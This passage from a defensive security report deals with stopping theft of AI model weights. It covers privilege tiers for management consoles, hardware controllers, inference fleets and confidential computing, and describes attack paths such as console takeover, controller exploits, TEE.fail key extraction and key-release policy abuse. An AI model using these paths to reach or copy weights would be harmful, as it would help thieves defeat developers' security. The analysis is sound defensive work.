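Each argument is right for some repositories. To decide which applies, the company can compare the people who can change the code with the people who can already read the models it loads. If everyone who can change the code can already read those models, the repository doesn't widen access and needs no stricter tier than the researchers. If anyone else can change the code, the company should remove their permission to do so or require two people for each merge. Shared libraries with many contributors will usually need the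 two-person rule. Code that runs with an infrastructure identity, such as the tool that submits training jobs, belongs in the highest tier.

A company can do this with all its code in one repository. Google keeps most of its source code in a single repository and requires the owners of each system to approve changes to that system. An AI developer could apply strict rules to the folders that hold shared training code but not to those that hold experiments.

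Researchers with equal access can still harm one another. One could hide weight-copying code in a colleague's experiment, and when the colleague ran it, the storage log would show the colleague's name. The permanent history that SLSA requires at Source L2 would show who had added the code. Source L2 doesn't require anyone to approve changes, so it is a reasonable minimum even for experiments.

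## Are fleet management, configuration and endpoint security consoles highest-tier systems?

A management console belongs in the highest tier if it can run commands on a node that handles the weights or on the laptop of a researcher who can load them. Companies use these consoles to install software, apply patches, change settings and look for intruders on thousands of machines at once. Requiring two people to merge code doesn't protect a training node from commands sent through a console. The staff who operate the consoles often work in IT support or security monitoring and may never have used the cluster.

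### One agent on every machine

Most of these products run a program called an agent on every machine. The agent usually has full rights, because it has to install software or inspect other programs. It connects to a central server and carries out the server's instructions, so anyone who can issue instructions from the server's console has the agent's rights on every machine.

Reducing the agent's rights is not straightforward. Microsoft's monitoring agent runs by default under the local system account, which has full control of the machine. A company can use a shared service account instead, but Microsoft advises against it because the agent would leave that account's credentials on every machine it monitors.

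In the control graph, the console has an arrow to each managed machine. Suppose 12 people administer a developer's training nodes, which run the company's standard security agent. If 30 other people in the security team can open a remote command line on any machine with that agent, 42 people have root on the nodes, but a list of cluster administrators would include only 12 of them.

SpecterOps advises its customers to put any system that can run code on a tier 0 machine into tier 0. It leaves this to a second phase, partly because there are often many such systems and partly because attacking through them takes more skill. ADSecurity, a site about securing Active Directory, counts it as a violation of the tier model if any management, inventory, security or virtualisation system outside tier 0 manages the directory's servers. TrustedSec, a security consultancy, reports that clients are too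 often reluctant to acknowledge that their patch management team is effectively in tier 0.

Microsoft's newer scheme puts management tools one plane below identity, but Microsoft warns that an attacker who captures either plane can often take control of the workloads indirectly. If administrators connect through a server to manage a tier 0 machine, Microsoft treats that server as tier 0 too.

By the same reasoning, each console belongs in the tier of the most sensitive machine it can control. At an AI developer, a management console can give access to model weights as directly as the identity provider can.

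### What each kind of operator can do

| Family | Examples | What an operator can do to a managed machine |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration management | Ansible, Puppet, Chef, Salt | Change any setting and run any program as root |
| Device management | Intune, Jamf, Configuration Manager | Install software, run scripts with full rights, erase the machine |
| Endpoint detection with remote response | CrowdStrike Falcon, Microsoft Defender for Endpoint | Open a command line, collect files, cut the machine off from the network |
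| Patching | Windows Server Update Services | Install software with full rights |
| Backup | Veeam, Commvault | Read every file the backup covers and restore altered ones |
| Hardware management controllers | Built into most servers | Restart the machine and change what it starts from |
| Provisioning servers | Foreman, MAAS | Choose the operating system for a new or reinstalled machine |

Configuration management tools differ in how fast they deliver changes. Puppet and Chef agents usually check for new instructions about every half hour, so a malicious setting would reach nearly the whole cluster in that time. Salt keeps a connection open and can deliver a command in seconds. Ansible, which has no permanent agent, logs in to each machine from a central one, so whoever controls the central machine has those logins.

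Companies usually keep the instructions for these tools in a repository, where they can require two people to merge a change. But Ansible and Salt also accept one-off commands that never pass through the repository, so an operator can still act alone unless the company restricts those commands too.

Device management matters most for researchers' laptops. In the ten-asset example, the laptop led to the researcher's account, which led to the weights. An operator who can run a script with full rights on the laptop can take the login tokens stored there. If the example had included a device console, it would have been the eleventh asset and the ninth with a path to a readable copy of the weights.

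Petri's *Why Microsoft Intune Belongs in the Tier 0 Identity Control Plane* also argues that an administrator of Intune, Microsoft's cloud service for managing devices, can weaken logins across a company without touching the identity service. Intune reports whether each device meets the company's security rules, and Microsoft's identity service can use that report to decide whether to admit the user. An administrator who relaxes the rules can therefore make logins less secure. This is a trade publication's opinion, but the dependency exists wherever a company has set up logins this way.

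Security analysts can obtain model weights without command-line access if their console can collect files from a training node or a copy of its memory. Many of these consoles run in the vendor's cloud, so the vendor would then have a copy too. Backup operators can read any checkpoint their system covers, so a developer should keep checkpoints out of the general office backup.

### Configuration Manager, the best-documented case

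Microsoft released Configuration Manager, often called SCCM, in 1994, and companies still use it to install software and operating systems on Windows machines. *Misconfiguration Manager* (Michael, 2024) reports that SpecterOps' testers find it in almost every Active Directory network they examine. Desktop or server administrators typically run it, and security teams may overlook it.

The most common serious mistake is giving too many rights to the account that managed machines use to fetch files over the network. The account needs very few rights, but Michael reports that companies often reuse a powerful one, sometimes one with control of the whole directory. In one test, the team started with an ordinary user's shared files and ended with administrator rights on every machine that Configuration Manager managed.

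Some companies also let Configuration Manager manage the directory's servers. An intruder who takes over Configuration Manager can then run programs on those servers and so control the directory.

A machine's history can also create a path to higher privileges. When Configuration Manager sets up a new computer, the account that adds it to the directory owns its directory record. If the company later turns that computer into a directory server, the setup account has a path to control everything in the directory. A training cluster could have a similar problem when staff move a node from a general pool into the pool reserved for the newest model. Anyone who could alter the node in its old pool may have left changes on it, so staff should reinstall it before moving it.

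The project catalogued 22 attack techniques when it began, and other researchers have since added more. SpecterOps' *Misconfiguration Manager* (2025), a one-year progress report, credits Microsoft with adding warnings about insecure settings. Microsoft has also reduced Configuration Manager's development team, which SpecterOps expects will slow security fixes. SpecterOps thinks many companies will keep using the product for years because newer tools can't yet do everything it does.

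SpecterOps' *Introducing ConfigManBearPig, a BloodHound OpenGraph Collector for SCCM* (2026) presents a free tool for finding these problems. The tool adds 20 new kinds of arrow to BloodHound's graph and can find every takeover technique in the catalogue, all but one of them from an account with no special privileges. An intruder with such an account could presumably see the same paths, so the company has good reason to look first.

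Configuration Manager is a Windows product, and training nodes generally run Linux, so few developers will use it on the cluster itself. But it may well manage researchers' laptops, or an office directory whose accounts the company copies into the research directory.

### Controllers beneath the operating system

Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart the server, check its hardware and update its firmware remotely. CISA (2023) announced joint guidance with the National Security Agency, explaining that these controllers work separately from the operating system, even when the server is shut down, and that companies often overlook their passwords, updates and network separation. The NSA's technical director for cybersecurity warned in the agency's own announcement that attackers could use a controller to run a critical server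 remotely while bypassing ordinary security tools.

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in controller firmware used in data centres and wrote nine working exploits. NVIDIA warns that a compromised controller can give an attacker lasting, hidden access to a whole fleet. Daily Security Review's *CISA Confirms Active Exploitation of Critical AMI MegaRAC BMC Vulnerability* describes attacks on a widely used make of controller firmware.

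A controller doesn't normally show its operator the server's memory, but the operator can restart the server from a different system image. If the cluster accepts the server back without checking it, the server will receive jobs and their credentials. Someone who controls a provisioning server can do this to many nodes, because large clusters often install every node from one central image. Both kinds of operator therefore belong in the highest tier if they can reach nodes that run sensitive jobs.

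A developer can weaken this path by requiring each node to prove what software it booted before the cluster gives it an identity, much as a key service can require proof before releasing a key. The provisioning server could then deliver only approved images, and the people who approve images would need the strictest controls. The proof is less reliable if an attacker has altered the node's firmware.

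Even if a node is emptied before repair, a technician who can change its controller's firmware could leave a malicious change that survives reinstalling the operating system. Staff should verify the firmware before the node returns to the sensitive pool. The controllers should have their own network that training jobs and office machines cannot reach. On rented machines, the cloud provider runs the controllers.

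### One accident and three attacks

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 gives the best measure of how far an agent can reach. The security company sent its agents a faulty file meant to help them recognise new threats, and Windows machines that loaded it crashed. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Some customers had deliberately kept their agents a version behind, but that setting applied to the agent program and not to the threat files.

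On 11 March 2026, attackers abused the Intune management console of Stryker, a US medical technology company, to erase thousands of devices, and Handala, a group backed by Iran, claimed responsibility (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). The attack disrupted manufacturing, ordering and shipping. Stryker told regulators that the attack had a material effect on first-quarter earnings.

The number of erased devices is uncertain. SlashID, a security vendor, notes that Handala claimed more than 200,000, while a source in press reports put the number at nearly 80,000. The lower number is more believable because the attackers had reason to exaggerate, but it comes from one unnamed person.

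Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) initially reported no malware. Investigators later found a malicious file that the attackers had used to run commands and hide their activity. The file could not spread, but the attackers didn't need it to, because Intune already reached the devices. Stryker products hosted on Amazon's and Google's clouds kept working, which the company attributed to their separation from its internal Microsoft systems. A training cluster that the office's device management could not reach would probably have escaped the same attack.

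In May 2026 attackers used a different console to steal credentials. Arctic Wolf's *FortiClient EMS Exploited via CVE-2026-35616 to Deliver EKZ Infostealer* describes attacks on a server that manages Fortinet's security software on employees' machines. A flaw let the attackers act as administrators without logging in. They then made managed machines run a program, disguised as a Fortinet patch, that stole passwords and browser cookies. Stolen cookies can let a thief get past a second login check. Fortinet had released fixes in early April, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical FortiClient EMS Vulnerability Exploited in Fresh Attacks*, so the victims were companies that hadn't installed them.

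For an AI developer, this kind of credential theft is a bigger worry than the erasure of devices at Stryker. The developer can replace an erased laptop, but a stolen session might let an attacker load a model checkpoint using the researcher's access.

Security products have the same weakness. NVD's *CVE-2026-34926* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in Trend Micro's Apex One that let someone who already had access to the product's server send malicious code to its agents. On 21 May, CISA added the flaw to its list of those under active attack. But the evidence of harm is thin. Help Net Security's *Actively exploited Trend Micro Apex One flaw gets CISA warning (CVE-2026-34926)* quotes the company as having seen "at least one attempt".

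### Should the most sensitive machines run a security agent?

A security agent on a training node might catch an intruder, but it also gives its operators and vendor a way into the node. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, advises companies to avoid putting third-party agents on directory servers, including antivirus, endpoint detection and backup agents. TrustedSec is a little more permissive and would allow software that the server requires and that can't run anywhere else, after a separate and detailed approval process.

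The argument for an agent is that defenders can't respond to an intrusion they haven't noticed. The State Department, for example, discovered the 2023 email theft through its own alert. An agent can record which programs ran on a node and what they opened, most of which network equipment can't detect. An intruder with root may be able to stop the agent from recording, but the agent could still send an alert before that happens.

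The agent adds more on a researcher's laptop than on a training node. Training nodes run few kinds of program and don't need email or web browsing. The company can also see unusual reads of a checkpoint in the storage log and terabytes leaving the building in network traffic. Researchers open attachments and visit websites on their laptops all day, often on home networks that the company can't monitor, so without an agent it would know very little about what happens on those machines.

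### Keeping detection while limiting the path

| Answer | On a training cluster | On researchers' laptops |
|---|---|---|
| Separate console | Worth the cost for sensitive weights | Worth the cost for people who can load those weights |
| Remote response disabled | Practical, since node administrators can investigate | Difficult when the laptop is far from the office |
| Two-person approval | For scripts, file collection and changes to settings | For scripts and erasing, but not for isolating one laptop |
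| Staged rollout | Start with nodes that can't read sensitive weights | Start with employees who have no access to the weights |
| No agent | Reasonable if storage and network monitoring are good | Too risky |

A separate console needs its own server, administrators and logins, because a new section of an existing system may not be separate. A company can divide Configuration Manager into sites, for example, but SpecterOps' *SCCM Hierarchy Takeover* (2023) explains that sites in the same hierarchy have no security boundary between them. An administrator role granted at any primary site spreads to the others, so an intruder who takes over one controls them all. A better model is Microsoft's recommendation to put virtualized directory servers on their own physical hosts and manage those hosts together with the directory servers, separately from the company's other virtual machines.

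Splitting the console makes it harder for analysts to follow an intruder from the office to the cluster. The research console can still send its alerts to the office security team without accepting commands from it, which preserves most of the combined view. If both consoles use the same vendor's product, however, a faulty file like CrowdStrike's could crash machines on both sides.

Disabling remote response removes analysts' command-line access, provided they can't turn it back on. If they also can't collect files or memory, they can read alerts from the cluster and stay in a lower tier. The vendor's updates still run with the agent's full rights, and the CrowdStrike crash came through an update. If the product allows it, a developer can turn off automatic updates on the cluster and build the agent into the node image. New versions would then go through the same review and signing as the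 rest of the image. The agent would receive information about new threats later than agents on laptops do, but the delay matters less on machines that run so few programs.

After the Stryker attack, CISA (2026) urged companies to require a second administrator's approval in Intune before anyone erases devices or changes scripts, applications or administrator roles. It also recommended narrower roles and phishing-resistant login methods, and suggested applying the same principles to other management software. Requiring approval would stop an intruder with only one administrator's account from erasing the fleet. As with other approval rules, someone who controls the identity provider or the server that enforces the rule could still bypass it.

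It would be safer for each machine to check two people's signatures itself before running a command. A developer could build this check for its own nodes but would have more trouble adding it to a commercial product for laptops.

Security teams may object that they can't wait for a second person to approve their actions while an intruder is active. One analyst can safely have the power to cut a machine off from the network, because doing so reveals no weights. However, someone could stop a training run by isolating every node. Limiting each person to, say, eight machines an hour without approval would allow a quick response to most intrusions while requiring approval for a mass shutdown.

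Staged rollout means sending a change to a small group of machines and waiting before sending it to the rest. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed, and the problem would have been obvious within minutes. Staging is much less effective against theft of model weights. One per cent of a 512-node cluster is about five nodes, and a job on any of them can usually read the whole checkpoint. The first group should therefore consist of nodes with no access to sensitive weights. Even then, a malicious update could stay inactive until it reached a node with that access.

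A cluster without a security agent can still depend on management consoles, because someone has to configure and repair the nodes. A developer can avoid a permanent configuration agent by having staff build each change into a new image and reinstall the nodes from it, never changing nodes in place. The people who build and approve that image are already in the highest tier, so this removes a console without adding another.

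For a developer that expects state attackers, the best arrangement on the cluster is probably fixed images with a security agent that accepts no remote commands. A small company is probably safer with one well-run console that requires two-person approval than with two consoles it doesn't have time to maintain.

The separate console for laptops can be small. If 60 researchers in a company of 2,000 can load the newest model, only those 60 laptops need to move to it from the office console. As people change projects, the company has to keep the list of laptops on the separate console matched to the list of people with access to the model. When someone gains access, they should get a new or freshly reinstalled laptop, because anyone with access to the office console could already have tampered with the old one.

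## Who can reach the weights in production inference fleets?

Anyone with root on an ordinary inference machine can usually read a complete copy of the model it serves. A large developer may have thousands of these machines, many of them in cloud companies' buildings. Most of the people who keep them running never need the weights, and newer accelerators can hide the weights from a machine's administrator. This hardware can take many operators out of the highest privilege tier. It does not stop people who choose the serving software or control the keys from getting the weights, and it is weak against someone who can physically open the machine.

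### From storage to accelerator memory

A finished model usually reaches its users like this:

1. A release manager approves a version, and a program copies the encrypted weights to storage in every region that will serve it.
2. The orchestrator chooses a machine and starts the serving program there.
3. The serving program fetches the weights, often keeping a copy on the machine's own disk, and gets the data key from the key service.
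4. It decrypts the weights in the machine's main memory and sends each accelerator its share.
5. The accelerators hold their shares until the program stops or staff replace the model.

On ordinary hardware, the weights are readable from the fourth step onward. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists who could read them with enough privilege: the host's operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides a machine into virtual machines), another customer on the same hardware, or someone with physical access.

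When a model is too large for one machine and is split across several, someone with root on any one of them can usually still get the whole weight file, because that machine's credential can fetch it, as in training.

### How many copies a fleet holds

Suppose a developer rents 40,000 NVIDIA B200 accelerators, the type Asad and Grunseid tested, in 5,000 machines of eight. The machines are in 12 regions belonging to three cloud companies. Each machine serves one copy of a model as large as the biggest *K2-Horizon* model, which takes up 750 of the machine's 1,464 usable gigabytes of accelerator memory. Each machine also caches the encrypted files on its disk, and each region stores the current and previous versions so staff can go back if a release fails.

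running copies = accelerators / accelerators per copy = 40,000 / 8 = 5,000

| Where | Copies | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | 5,000 | Anyone with root on the machine |
| Disks of the serving machines | 5,000 | Anyone who also has the key |
| Regional storage, two versions | 24 | Anyone who also has the key |

That makes 10,024 copies. If the developer stored each weight in one byte instead of two, the model would fit on four accelerators, and the same fleet would run 10,000 copies instead of 5,000. Developers have a good commercial reason to do this. Asad and Grunseid served a model with 229 billion weights on four accelerators at 94% of the speed they got from eight.

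A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so the risk depends more on how many people can reach any copy than on how many copies exist. Adding five thousand machines with the same software and administrators gives few more people access. A second cloud company brings its own hypervisor administrators, identity system and technicians. Spreading the fleet over three companies therefore probably widens access more than doubling its size at one company.

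The fleet is also too large for a person to give approval each time a machine loads the model. If every machine reloads once a week, the key service handles about 30 requests an hour. Instead, two people can approve a model version and its serving program once, and the key service can then release the key to any machine that proves it is running that program.

### What each operator needs

| Role | The weights | The machine | Metrics |
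|---|---|---|---|
| On-call reliability engineers | No | Rarely, for faults that survive a restart | Enough for most faults, with commands to restart machines and move traffic |
| Performance engineers | For some tests | Yes, with profiling tools | Not enough |
| Release managers | No | No | Enough, with test results and the version's fingerprint |
| Cloud provider staff | No | Yes, the host and its network | Enough to find most faults |
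| Data centre technicians | No | Yes, physically | Enough to find the broken part |

Performance engineers are the only people in the table whose work sometimes depends on the real weights. They can do much of it on a test machine loaded with random numbers, because the time an accelerator takes to multiply two numbers hardly depends on what the numbers are. The work requires the real weights when a model uses only some of its weights for each token, because the real weights determine which accelerators get busy, and when a model has been compressed, because someone has to check that its answers are still good. An automated job can run the quality check and return only the scores.

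Release managers choose the program that loads the model, even though they don't need access to the weights or the machine. They belong in the highest tier, like anyone else who approves software that can read the weights.

Cloud companies can reduce their own staff's access without special accelerators. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes the engine behind Bedrock, Amazon's service for using other companies' models. Amazon's operators cannot sign in to the machines that run it, so they administer them through automation and restricted interfaces.

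AWS presents this as protection for customers' prompts and answers, but the lack of logins should also make it much harder for its operators to reach the weights. Anyone who can change Mantle's software or automation could still reach them. AWS's *Try the new console experience in Amazon Bedrock* lists both GPT and Claude models on Mantle, so a state that recruited someone with that access might reach the models of two leading developers.

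Customers also can't easily check a promise like this. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, makes this point about Nitro, the older Amazon system that Mantle follows. Amazon had an outside party verify Nitro's design. The paper also warns that a provider whose staff can't log in to a customer's machines may still have administrative interfaces that can copy or reconfigure those machines.

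### Easier to lock down than research, and harder to keep private

Unlike research code, a well-designed program for loading and running models can serve many different models and may not need frequent changes, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out. Reviewers therefore have time to read it. The developer and the cloud company can also each build it from the same source and check that they get identical files.

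The interface can be narrow too. Users send text or images and get back answers that are tiny compared with the model, so a serving machine has no reason to send out anything close to 750 gigabytes. Users also never want to look at individual weights, as a researcher might.

But the fleet has to accept requests from strangers at all hours. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) contrasts weights with cryptocurrency and the most sensitive signing keys, which their owners can keep offline. Weights are useful only while loaded somewhere that users or researchers can reach.

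A developer can reduce this exposure by handling logins, billing and internet connections on separate machines that have no access to the weights. The serving program still has to process whatever users send, so it should have permission to load only its own model, and its machine should connect to the internet only through those separate machines.

On balance, production is the better place to start restricting access, because a rule that would interrupt researchers several times a day might affect a serving team once a month.

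### How a machine proves it can have the key

Confidential computing began with CPUs, but most of the work in an inference machine happens on accelerators. NVIDIA's accelerators can provide it only when paired with an Intel or AMD CPU that can run a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host's administrator can't read.

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain how the two join up. Adding the accelerator to the key release that can protect stored checkpoints gives this sequence:

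1. The processor starts the confidential virtual machine and encrypts its memory.
2. The accelerator starts, accepting only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
3. The accelerator and its driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, agree on a secret key for their messages.
4. The accelerator reports its identity and firmware, and signs the report with a key that NVIDIA fused into the chip at the factory. The processor signs a similar report about the virtual machine.
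5. A verification service compares both reports with a list of known good values, and if they match, the key service releases the data key to the virtual machine.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the accelerator, and puts them in a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer.
7. The accelerator collects them from the buffer and decrypts them in its own protected memory.

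The host's administrator can see only encrypted data in the buffer. Management controllers get little more than health readings from the accelerator. NVIDIA also switches off the chip's debugging port in this mode.

NVIDIA runs its own verification service. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the check normally happens once, at startup, so it doesn't delay users' requests. A machine that an intruder takes over later therefore keeps the weights it has already received. Thiergart and colleagues ask for continuous checking at SL5, with logs that reveal tampering.

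A developer that relies on NVIDIA's service also has to add some of NVIDIA's staff to its control graph, because someone who could alter the list of good values or sign new firmware could get an unsafe machine approved.

Protection for the links between accelerators depends on the accelerator generation. NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, does not encrypt traffic over NVLink, the company's fast connection between accelerators. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) adds that the H100 also leaves data in its own memory unencrypted, and that the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both NVLink traffic and memory.

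Blackwell supports up to eight accelerators in one confidential virtual machine, which is enough for each copy in the 5,000-machine example. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protection to a whole rack.

Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks the usual method of moving data directly between a network card and an accelerator. This slows any model spread over several machines, as well as fleets that process prompts on one machine and generate answers on another. A newer standard for connecting devices should remove this restriction, but their hardware didn't yet support it.

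### What the host administrator can still do

The host's administrator can still switch the machine off, disconnect its accelerators or cut its network. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) also assumes an attacker who can move accelerators between virtual machines, try to replace their firmware and intercept traffic on its way to them. The design is meant to keep the data secret through all of this, but it doesn't guarantee that the service will stay up, so an administrator has almost as much power to cause an outage as before.

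Confidential computing also offers little protection from someone who can edit the rules for releasing the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account at its cloud company. The intruder finds the encrypted weights in storage and makes a simple policy change that lets them decrypt the weights, without ever needing access to the protected machines.

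Administrators who control the decryption key have more power in a fleet than at the main checkpoint store, where a separate team can guard the encrypted files. A fleet spreads those files across thousands of disks at several companies, so the rules for releasing the key are the main barrier left.

The developer can keep the key service out of the cloud company's reach by running its own on separate premises. It then has to build the service, protect the keys and check the machines' reports correctly, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that each task can be difficult.

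On one reading, RAND's rule that the key must never leave the protected environment effectively requires the key service to run inside it. Some protected environments have no permanent storage, so the service must stay on continuously and keep the key in memory. A developer doing this would want to run the service in several buildings, because a power cut at a single site could destroy the only key.

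For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until someone needs to load the weights. That would work for a model that a few staff use occasionally, but not for a fleet that reloads 30 times an hour and so needs the service all the time.

### What it costs

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, made the best recent measurements of how much confidential inference slows a system. They ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. Systems with tuned software lost 1–3% of their throughput (tokens produced per second), while unmodified software often lost 30–40%.

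Most of the larger loss comes from sending instructions from the processor to the accelerator, which takes about 12 microseconds longer per instruction in confidential mode. In one test, ordinary serving software sent about 185 instructions for each step of text generation, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.5 milliseconds. Engineers can avoid most of this delay by bundling instructions and copying results back in the background.

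The loss also depends on the length of the answer. In one set of tests, it fell from 14% for 256-token answers to about 1% for 2,048-token answers, because processing the prompt creates most of the encrypted traffic between accelerators.

NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance. Its table for the newer B300 shows losses of 1.0% to 7.5%, averaging just under 4%. Only two of the 14 settings lost 2% or less. Both sets of figures come from companies that want to sell the technology, but they agree fairly well. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites a loss of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion.

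Planning by the average throughput gap can still go wrong. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that the gap was fairly steady, but the larger of its two models could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode.

The developer with 40,000 accelerators would need about 1,240 more to make up for a 3% loss. A 35% loss would require more than 21,000 more, so a team that gave up after trying the unmodified software would have had good reason.

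Loading also gets slower. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, data reached the accelerator at 3.5 gigabytes a second instead of 51.6. At those speeds, eight accelerators loading their shares of the 750-gigabyte model at once would take 27 seconds instead of two. The delay hardly matters for a program that then runs for days.

The technology reduces performance more in training than in inference. Asad and Grunseid measured a 10–13% loss when training on eight accelerators, and 24% with one compressed number format. They didn't test training across several machines, where the slower network path would probably add to the loss. For now, the technology suits inference much better than frontier training.

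### Known gaps

Thiergart and colleagues object that Blackwell relies on the processor's protected environment for memory isolation and code checks, which they think the accelerator should control itself. Gu and colleagues agree that an intruder who gets into the confidential virtual machine effectively defeats the accelerator's protection too. Researchers have published a series of flaws in both Intel's and AMD's versions of the protected environment, and fixing them requires prompt firmware updates. A developer that rents machines relies on the cloud company to install those updates.

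Physical attack is the more serious problem. Thiergart and colleagues write that vendors' threat models exclude it. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated" physical attacks but aims to stop basic ones, including devices that read the data passing between the processor and its memory.

An attack called TEE.fail uses such a device. SecurityWeek reports that researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech placed one between a processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments, including keys that sign a machine's reports about itself. With those signing keys, an attacker can run AI programs without protection while the machine still passes NVIDIA's checks.

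A key service that accepts reports from any genuine processor is especially exposed, because the attacker could take the signing key from their own machine. The developer should accept reports only from processors in machines it has listed, and only from inside the production network. Neither rule helps if the attacker can work on one of the listed machines.

NVIDIA's closed design makes other weaknesses harder to find. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct much of the design from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages. They tested single H100s, so their results may not carry over to Blackwell's links between accelerators. They reported all their security findings to NVIDIA.

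Even if an accelerator's design is correct and every operation it accepts is harmless on its own, a hostile host might be able to arrange several operations so that together they send weights out. Thiergart and colleagues say current products have no defence against this. They suggest firmware that accepts operations only in an approved order, or larger combined operations verified in advance. Ascend-CC, a research design for another make of accelerator, takes the first approach and doesn't rely on the processor.

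The commercial market for confidential inference is mostly concerned with protecting users' data, not model weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* lists several small providers that already offer confidential inference and describes a preview from Microsoft's Azure, but it treats the technology mainly as a way to hide users' prompts and answers from whoever runs the machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat hiding the prompts and hiding the weights as independent goals that need separate designs, so a product sold for one may not achieve the other.

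### Debugging a live fault

If one of the 5,000 machines starts giving garbled answers a few times an hour, the on-call engineer can take it out of service while the other 4,999 keep running. Engineers have much less freedom with a large training job, because a fault on one node can stop the whole run. Restarting the faulty machine may fix the problem, but it also destroys evidence of the cause.

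Engineers tend to ask for direct access when a fault comes back after a restart, appears only under real traffic and leaves nothing useful in the logs. Three alternatives expose less.

One option is to record the request that failed and replay it on a test machine. If the program crashes or hangs, random weights may be enough to reproduce the fault. Garbled answers probably need the real weights, but an automated job can run the test and show the engineer only the output and the timing. But the request may contain a user's private text, and some faults depend on what else the machine was doing, so the engineer may need to replay several minutes of traffic from many users.

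Instead of a full memory dump, the serving program can also write a redacted one, a small file showing which functions were running, how much memory each used and what errors they returned. The program should work from a list of what to include, because a filter that searches for things to remove can miss some. The file should still stay in the production environment until someone has checked it.

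The last is a supervised session, in which a second engineer watches every command and can end the connection. Anthropic's *Frontier model security* recommends time-limited privileges for critical production systems, with a coworker approving each request. Supervision goes further because the second engineer also sees what happens after approval. It works only if that engineer understands the commands. The machine should also have no outside connection during the session.

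Even this option is unavailable at SL5, because Thiergart and colleagues prohibit interactive coding environments inside a weight enclave. An engineer would have to write a diagnostic program, have it tested and signed, and then run it. That delay is tolerable for a fault on one machine but would be painful if the fault were spreading through the fleet.

Confidential computing imposes some of these limits automatically. An engineer with root access to the host can no longer see the model, and NVIDIA disables detailed profiling of the accelerator because the measurements could reveal what it is processing. Asad and Grunseid could still measure overall speed and activity on the processor.

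NVIDIA provides a development mode that keeps the encryption but turns the performance counters back on. Engineers can use it on test machines with substitute weights. The key service should never release a production key to a machine in that mode.

Repairs become simpler because the keys that protect the running model disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the accelerator resets, and an encrypted cache on the disk is useless without the data key. But while the machine is off, a technician could fit a device that intercepts memory traffic once it restarts, so removing the workload before the repair doesn't prevent an attack like TEE.fail. Someone still has to watch the repair or inspect the machine before it returns to service.

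### Inference roles with and without the hardware

The assignments below assume a sensitive model. The last column also assumes that the protected virtual machine allows no logins and that two people approve its software.

| Role | Ordinary hardware | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability engineers with dashboards and fixed commands | Lower tier | Lower tier |
| Reliability engineers who can log in to serving machines | Highest tier | Lower tier |
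| Performance engineers with root on production machines | Highest tier | Lower tier |
| Performance engineers who can open the real weights | Weight-reading access | Weight-reading access |
| Release managers and approvers of serving software | Highest tier | Highest tier |
| People who can change the rules for releasing keys | Highest tier | Highest tier |
| Cloud staff who administer hosts remotely | Highest tier | Lower tier, except perhaps at SL5 |
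| Technicians who work on serving machines alone | Highest tier | Highest tier at SL4 and SL5 |

Remote cloud administrators are the hardest to classify. Confidential computing is meant to keep them out, and it probably works against criminals or a dishonest employee. But a top-priority state operation might know of an unpublished flaw in the processor's protection, and an administrator it recruited would be well placed to exploit it.

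Thiergart and colleagues would restrict technicians by requiring two authorised people to be present at all times in areas that hold protected systems, and an escort for anyone who lacks the highest clearance, including vendors' staff. A developer that owns its data centre can impose these rules, but one that rents a few hundred machines in a shared building has much less say over access and may do better to keep its most sensitive model elsewhere.

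The lower assignments also hold only if every machine that can get the key has the hardware. If the developer in the example ran the same model on 4,500 confidential machines and on 500 older ones at another cloud company, that company's host administrators would still be in the highest tier. The developer could instead use the older machines for a less sensitive model, encrypted under a different key.

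## What do researchers need to do with checkpoints, and can it be done without raw copies?

Research is harder to restrict than production because researchers keep changing the programs they run, but they don't necessarily need their own copies of the model. In most research tasks, a program has to read the weights, but the researcher only has to see its output. The difficult tasks are those where the researcher can't say in advance what to look for, mostly interpretability and some debugging.

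### Seven tasks and what each one needs

| Task | What the program has to read | What the researcher has to see |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The weights, through a serving program | Answers and scores, sometimes activations |
| Fine-tuning | The weights and their gradients | Error curves and test scores |
| Reinforcement learning | The same, with fresh weights sent often to the machines that generate answers | Sample answers, rewards and test scores |
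| Interpretability | The weights | Activations, gradients or a summary of them, and occasionally the weights themselves |
| Debugging a failed run | Logs, and sometimes the checkpoint | Error messages and statistics for each layer |
| Format conversion | The old file, to write a new one | A fingerprint of the new file and its test scores |
| Moving a checkpoint | The encrypted file only | Confirmation that the fingerprints match |

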